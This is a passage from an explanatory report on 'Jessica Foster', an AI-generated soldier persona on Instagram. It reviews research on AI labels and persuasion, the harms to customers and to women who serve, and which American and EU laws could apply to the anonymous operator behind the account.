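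Researchers could test the argument by comparing the followers and engagement of AI personas before and after their operators add the "AI-generated profile" label under Instagram's August 2026 rule. If few people left, Diaz would have a much stronger case. No one seems to have published such a comparison yet.

### What an AI label changes

*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarises several experiments on single posts, which give a partial answer. Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that explain how a post was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but a plain AI label had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Another experiment found no significant change in reported engagement when a label was present. Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after that person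 disclosed using AI.

A label on Foster's posts would therefore probably have reduced belief in her and trust in whoever ran the account, but the account would probably have lost fewer likes than one might expect. This gives Diaz some support, since a person can stop believing a picture and still like it. But intending to like one post is a small commitment, and a man who tips because he thinks he is getting to know a soldier might react much more strongly to a label.

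Labels can also have an unwanted effect on posts without them. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. But the same participants became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. If Foster's operator had labelled only her videos, as Instagram required, some followers might have taken the missing label on the Maduro picture as a sign that it was genuine.

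None of these experiments, as LeeYouk describes them, measured whether a label stops a picture from changing someone's political views. In a more political study, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a planned campaign conversation on an issue they cared about. Some read that they would talk to a human campaigner, and others that they would talk to an AI chatbot. In both countries people found the chatbot less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions, and they trusted the organisation behind it less.

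People can disapprove of a method and still be influenced by it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to a description, and nobody in their experiment talked to a chatbot. Their result mainly suggests that a campaign caught using undisclosed AI personas would lose people's trust, but Foster's operator was anonymous and had no such reputation to lose.

### Whether the posts changed anyone's politics

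Foster's posts got people to follow the account, leave comments and, in some cases, pay. Nobody measured followers' views before and after they saw the posts, so it is unknown whether the posts also affected anyone's opinion of Trump, the Army or the war with Iran. If most followers already supported Trump, there were few left to convert.

Studies of AI persuasion offer only indirect evidence. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite a growing number of studies in which AI-written messages or chatbot conversations changed people's minds. But in most of this research, participants have to read the message or take part in the conversation, so the effects may not carry over to everyday life.

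Foster's followers could scroll past her posts in a second. Pictures also differ from chatbots in several ways, which makes it harder still to apply these results to her account:

- A chatbot gives reasons and can answer objections. A picture of a woman on a warship contains no argument, which probably makes it weaker at changing someone's mind about a policy.
- Persuading people means changing what they think, while Foster mostly agreed with her followers. Agreement might make supporters more enthusiastic or more willing to vote, and a measure of policy opinion would miss that.
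- Pictures can leave a false impression of an event. A follower might come away thinking that American forces were relaxed and safe in the Strait of Hormuz without changing his opinion of the war.
- In an experiment, researchers decide who talks to a chatbot, but Foster's followers chose her. People who like a persona may be easier to influence, or may have nothing left to be persuaded of.

The results on chatbots apply more directly to Foster's paid page, which promised a reply to every message. An operator could use those private chats to influence subscribers through argument, but would reach far fewer people than through the public feed. There is no evidence that Foster's operator tried to influence subscribers this way.

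Most AI-generated political images reach few people. In the Canadian election study, Livernoche and colleagues found that politically harmful ones accounted for only 0.1 percent of all views on X. Realistic fabrications were rarer than other kinds but drew more views than most of the political categories. Foster's pictures with presidents are of this realistic kind, and an account with a million followers is unusual, so we can't infer much about her reach from the low overall figure.

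### Harms that do not depend on belief

Customers could be misled about what they paid for whether or not they believed Foster was real. Silverman and Mantzarlis report that the OnlyFans photos showed a real woman. If so, a man who thought Foster was real would have been paying for pictures of somebody else. A man who had worked out that the Instagram pictures were AI-generated would also have been misled if he expected AI-generated pictures on OnlyFans.

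Daniel Schiff of Purdue University told Tuquero that people who follow links from such accounts may also expose themselves to cyberattacks and theft of their information. No one has reported this happening through Foster's links, which led to established subscription sites.

Kat Tenbarge complained that the account objectified women who serve, which affects people who never followed it. Diaz also quotes her as saying that it "softens and glamorizes and sexualizes" the US military. The account showed Army life largely as pillow fights, bare feet and photo opportunities, and an early caption linked joining up with sleeping with 28 people. A viewer who knows that Foster is invented may still come away with a lower opinion of real women soldiers, just as an advertisement can leave an impression on people who know it uses actors.

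Nobody has measured whether the account had that effect, and men were looking at pin-ups of women in uniform long before AI. An AI persona does remove one limit, since no real soldier or model has to agree to the pictures. The operator makes money from the account even if it damages the reputation of women in the Army.

In August 2025, three months before Foster's first post, the conservative channel One America News broadcast AI-generated pictures of women soldiers, according to eWeek's *Deepfake Images of Female Soldiers Air on Trump-Favorite OAN Network* (2025). The pictures appeared while Matt Gaetz, the former congressman who had once replied to "Erica Marsh", was interviewing a Defense Department spokeswoman in a segment that praised an alleged surge in women joining the military.

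Fakes also give people a reason to doubt genuine pictures. This helps anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence as AI, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend." Sincere mistakes are common too. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, participants mistook more than a third of the real videos for AI. The group that accused the New York Times of fabricating its photograph of a crowd in Tehran made the same kind of error before a much larger audience.

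Shannon Razsadin of the Military Family Advisory Network told Tuquero that soldiers' families who see AI-generated videos of service members are questioning what is real. The armed forces and military charities send families verified information through the same platforms, and Razsadin says the fakes undermine trust in those sources too.

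## Which laws cover an invented soldier

Instagram removed Jessica Foster's account on 19 March 2026, before the main laws on labelling AI-generated people took effect. A case over her sixteen weeks online would have to rely on older American laws against false war heroes, unauthorised uniforms and fraud. Most of those laws were written for living impostors and are hard to apply to an invented soldier.

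### Medals and rank

Americans call lying about military service "stolen valor", but the U.S. Congress' *Stolen Valor Act of 2013* is much narrower. The act made it a crime to pose as the holder of certain decorations to obtain money or another tangible benefit, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers the Medal of Honor, the services' crosses for valour, the Silver Star, the Purple Heart and several combat awards, such as the Combat Infantryman's Badge.

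Foster's operator clearly wanted money, since the profile linked to a paid page. But Foster's muddled insignia indicated only ranks and Ranger training, neither of which is on the list, so falsely claiming them to sell pictures doesn't break this law.

One of the pictures could still contain a listed badge, because image generators learn from photographs of real soldiers. No report mentions one, and prosecutors would have to show that the operator meant to claim it. An operator who confused a sergeant's insignia with a general's may not have known what the badges meant. The law also applies to a person who "holds oneself out" as a recipient, and it is unclear whether writing captions as an invented soldier counts.

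The Supreme Court struck down an earlier version of the law, from 2005, which punished any false claim to a medal, whatever the reason. In *United States v. Alvarez*, Justice Anthony Kennedy (2012) describes how Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely introduced himself at a 2007 meeting as a retired marine with the Medal of Honor, apparently only to gain respect. The vote was six to three, but two of the six justices relied on narrower reasoning than Kennedy's, according to the United States Courts' *Holding*.

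In a passage of *United States v. Alvarez* reprinted by Oxford University Press, Kennedy wrote that the government may restrict false claims made to commit fraud or "secure moneys". The 2013 law stays within that limit, so Congress could probably extend it to false claims of rank or service made for money, which would cover Foster's operator. A ban on all invented soldiers would probably fail for the same reason as the 2005 law.

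Kennedy also argued that public ridicule and a searchable list of medal winners could protect military honours without a criminal law. That worked only partly with Foster, whose account kept growing after people exposed her.

### Uniforms that nobody wore

Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person who wears an American military uniform without authority, or anything similar to a distinctive part of one, can go to prison for up to six months. Title 10 generally allows only members of the armed forces to wear their uniforms. Both rules cover people who wear a uniform, but Foster does not exist, and her operator only made pictures of a uniform. The rules could apply to the woman in the OnlyFans photographs if she wore a uniform in the United States, but nobody has reported that she did.

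A neighbouring section of Title 18 comes closer to applying. It covers anyone who "photographs, prints, or in any other manner makes" a likeness of an official badge or insignia without permission under the regulations, even if they don't wear the badge or intend to deceive. Read literally, it might cover an AI-generated picture of an Army rank badge. But this reading is untested, and it would also make the law cover many press photographs and film posters. After *Alvarez*, a court would have good reason to reject it.

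### Fraud and deception

The federal wire fraud law does not depend on medals or uniforms. It covers schemes to obtain money through lies sent electronically across state or national borders, and the maximum sentence is usually 20 years. Prosecutors would have to prove roughly four things about Foster's operator:

1. The operator knowingly lied. Whoever generated the pictures knew that Foster was not a living soldier.
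2. The purpose was to get money. The profile link is good evidence of this.
3. The lie was material, meaning that it could influence a customer's decision to pay. This is the hardest part, since some of Emily Hart's subscribers said they knew she was AI and supported her anyway.
4. The operator used interstate or international communications, as almost any Instagram account does.

The operator could argue that customers received the pictures they paid for. That defence became weaker in 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* that prosecutors do not have to show that a defendant meant to cause the customer an overall financial loss. Prosecutors would still need evidence of what Foster's customers read before paying, and no customer has described this publicly.

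A civil case by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, would be easier because the FTC does not have to prove intent. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to their choice. Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* (2026), a law firm's guide to AI in advertising, notes that the FTC also bans fabricated customer testimonials, but that rule does not apply because Foster's operator never presented her as a satisfied customer.

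Fanvue's "generated or enhanced" label would help the operator's defence, because a man who read it before paying could hardly claim he had expected ordinary photographs. But "enhanced" could also describe retouched pictures of a real woman, and the page's line about not being a robot made that reading more likely.

The label's location is also a problem for the operator, who presented Foster as a soldier on Instagram, but the label was on another site. According to Croke Fairchild's summary of the FTC's standard, a disclosure should appear close to the relevant content and not behind a hyperlink. American courts have also found deception where a seller attracted customers with a false claim, even though the seller corrected it before the sale.

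The label would not affect claims about the earlier OnlyFans sales. Those customers could complain that they had apparently paid for photographs of a different, real woman. The ban on deceptive business practices fits the known facts best of the laws in force in March 2026.

### Disclosure laws that came too late

New York, California and the European Union had passed laws on disclosing AI-generated material before Instagram removed Foster's account, but none of the relevant duties applied yet.

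| Law | Who must act | Date of application | In force in March 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's synthetic performer law | Sellers who create advertisements | 9 June 2026 | No |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of large AI tools | 2 August 2026, delayed from 1 January | No |
| California AI Transparency Act, as amended | Large online platforms | 1 January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | No |
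| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers of AI tools | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for tools already on the market | No |

Foster fits New York's definition of a synthetic performer almost exactly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines the term as a digital creation meant to look like a human performer who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". A seller who knowingly uses one in an advertisement must disclose that conspicuously. The governor signed the law on 11 December 2025, two weeks after Foster's first post.

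If the account had still been online in June, the main dispute would have been over which posts were advertisements. The bio, with a hand pointing to a paid page, looks like an advertisement, but a picture of Foster with Trump that offers nothing for sale is less clear. The law also exempts promotions for films, video games and other expressive works if the synthetic performer's use in the promotion is consistent with its use in the work. An operator might claim this exemption by arguing that Foster's free pictures promoted other pictures of her. That argument would be weaker for the OnlyFans page if its photographs showed a real woman.

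The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't define a single violation. If the whole account counted as one, Foster's operator would owe $1,000. If each of 50 posts counted separately, the total would be

$1,000 + 49 × $5,000 = $246,000.

Croke Fairchild also considers it unsettled whether the law applies to advertisers outside New York. The law does not specify who will enforce it, but the firm expects the state's attorney general to do so. Opponents could challenge the law as compelled speech, but the firm knew of no major lawsuit against it as of 31 August. California legislators were considering a similar bill that summer. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*, the bill would apply even to advertisers who did not know that a performer was synthetic, but only if the advertisement featured the performer prominently,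 a condition Foster would easily meet.

The law California had already passed does not require people like Foster's operator to label AI content. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that makers of covered AI tools must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* applies these requirements to tools with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The law was due to start on 1 January 2026, but the governor signed a delay on 13 October 2025, as Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports. On the original schedule, it would have covered the last eleven weeks of Foster's account, but her operator could still have declined the visible label and removed the hidden one.

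Article 50 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that imposes duties on both toolmakers and the people who use their tools. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) calls these users "deployers" and excludes purely personal, non-professional activity. Selling subscriptions would make it hard for Foster's operator to claim that exclusion. Deployers must disclose a deepfake no later than a person's first exposure to it, so a label on Fanvue would come too late for someone who had already seen the pictures on Instagram.

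A picture of Foster with Trump counts as a deepfake because it realistically shows an existing person in an invented scene. It is less certain whether pictures of Foster alone count, since the EU definition refers to existing people, objects, places and events. The Commission's final guidelines extend the definition to "plausibly existing subjects", according to the European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*. A realistic soldier seems to fit that description, but the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the definition more narrowly.

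EU legislators changed some of the Act's dates in July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that makers of AI tools already on the market before 2 August got until 2 December to mark their output in a form that software can read. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay did not extend to deployers of deepfakes. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and says material published before the duties began does not need a label. Foster's original posts would therefore have been exempt even if they had stayed online.

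### Trump's and Messi's likenesses

An AI label would not settle whether the operator could legally use real people's faces. New York's Civil Rights Law lets a living person sue over the use of their name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and the new disclosure law does not change that right. Other states have similar rules.

Messi could argue that companies pay him for his image and that Foster's operator used it to attract customers to a paid page. The operator could answer that the picture concerned a public event and did not itself advertise anything. Trump could make the same complaint, but the pictures flattered him. There is no report that either man has objected. A defamation case would be difficult because falsely showing the men meeting a soldier hardly damages their reputations.

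### The missing defendant

A prosecutor or regulator would first have to find the operator. Meta and the two subscription sites should have useful records, but Fanvue and the company behind OnlyFans are British, so American investigators might need help from Britain.

If the operator lives abroad, the minor offences are almost useless, because extradition treaties usually require a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. That rules out false claims to medals and unauthorised uniforms. Wire fraud would qualify, but a prosecutor might not pursue someone overseas for a series of ten-dollar tips. The FTC can act against foreign businesses that mislead Americans, though it may struggle to collect any money. The EU's guidelines cover people outside the Union who post deepfakes on the open internet, but officials cannot fine an operator they cannot identify.

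A copy of the account, under the name "Anna Blackwell", appeared on X in November 2026, when the New York law and the EU's duties for deployers were both in force. The EU guidelines exclude people who only distribute AI material that others made from those duties. Someone who only reposted Foster's old pictures would therefore apparently not have to label them, but someone who used one to generate a new picture could have to. Lead Stories found several other AI-generated images on Blackwell's account, but it is unknown who made them. The account has no reported sales or paid links that would bring it under New York's advertising law.

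No published account of Foster, Blackwell or Emily Hart mentions a criminal charge, a regulator's case or a lawsuit. An investigation could still be under way, since authorities often keep the early stages secret. Sam spoke publicly about making money from Hart, but under a pseudonym and from India.

All the known penalties came from companies, which applied them unevenly. Silverman and Mantzarlis report that Meta removed accounts with fake celebrity pictures after Indicator's first inquiry but left many other AI personas online without labels.

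### Operators, toolmakers and platforms

It makes sense to require operators to label their personas, because they know for certain that the personas are invented, but operators are hard to find and have little reason to comply. New York's law relies entirely on operators because it exempts the media that carry their advertisements.

Toolmakers are fewer and easier to identify than account operators. A rule requiring them to mark their output can work without the operator's cooperation as long as the mark stays in the file, but a screenshot can remove it. California's threshold leaves out smaller tools, and people who run a model on their own computers may be able to turn the marking off.

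The European Commission does not treat platforms as deployers when they just carry other people's material, and only encourages them to preserve markings. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to check posts for provenance data. Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including authorisation requirements enters into force* puts the threshold for platforms at two million monthly users, far below Instagram's audience.

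California's approach could therefore have identified Foster's pictures as AI-generated, even without her operator's help, if a covered tool had made them and the files still contained the tool's data. It would miss pictures without that data, but Instagram's August rule on AI-generated profiles covers those too.
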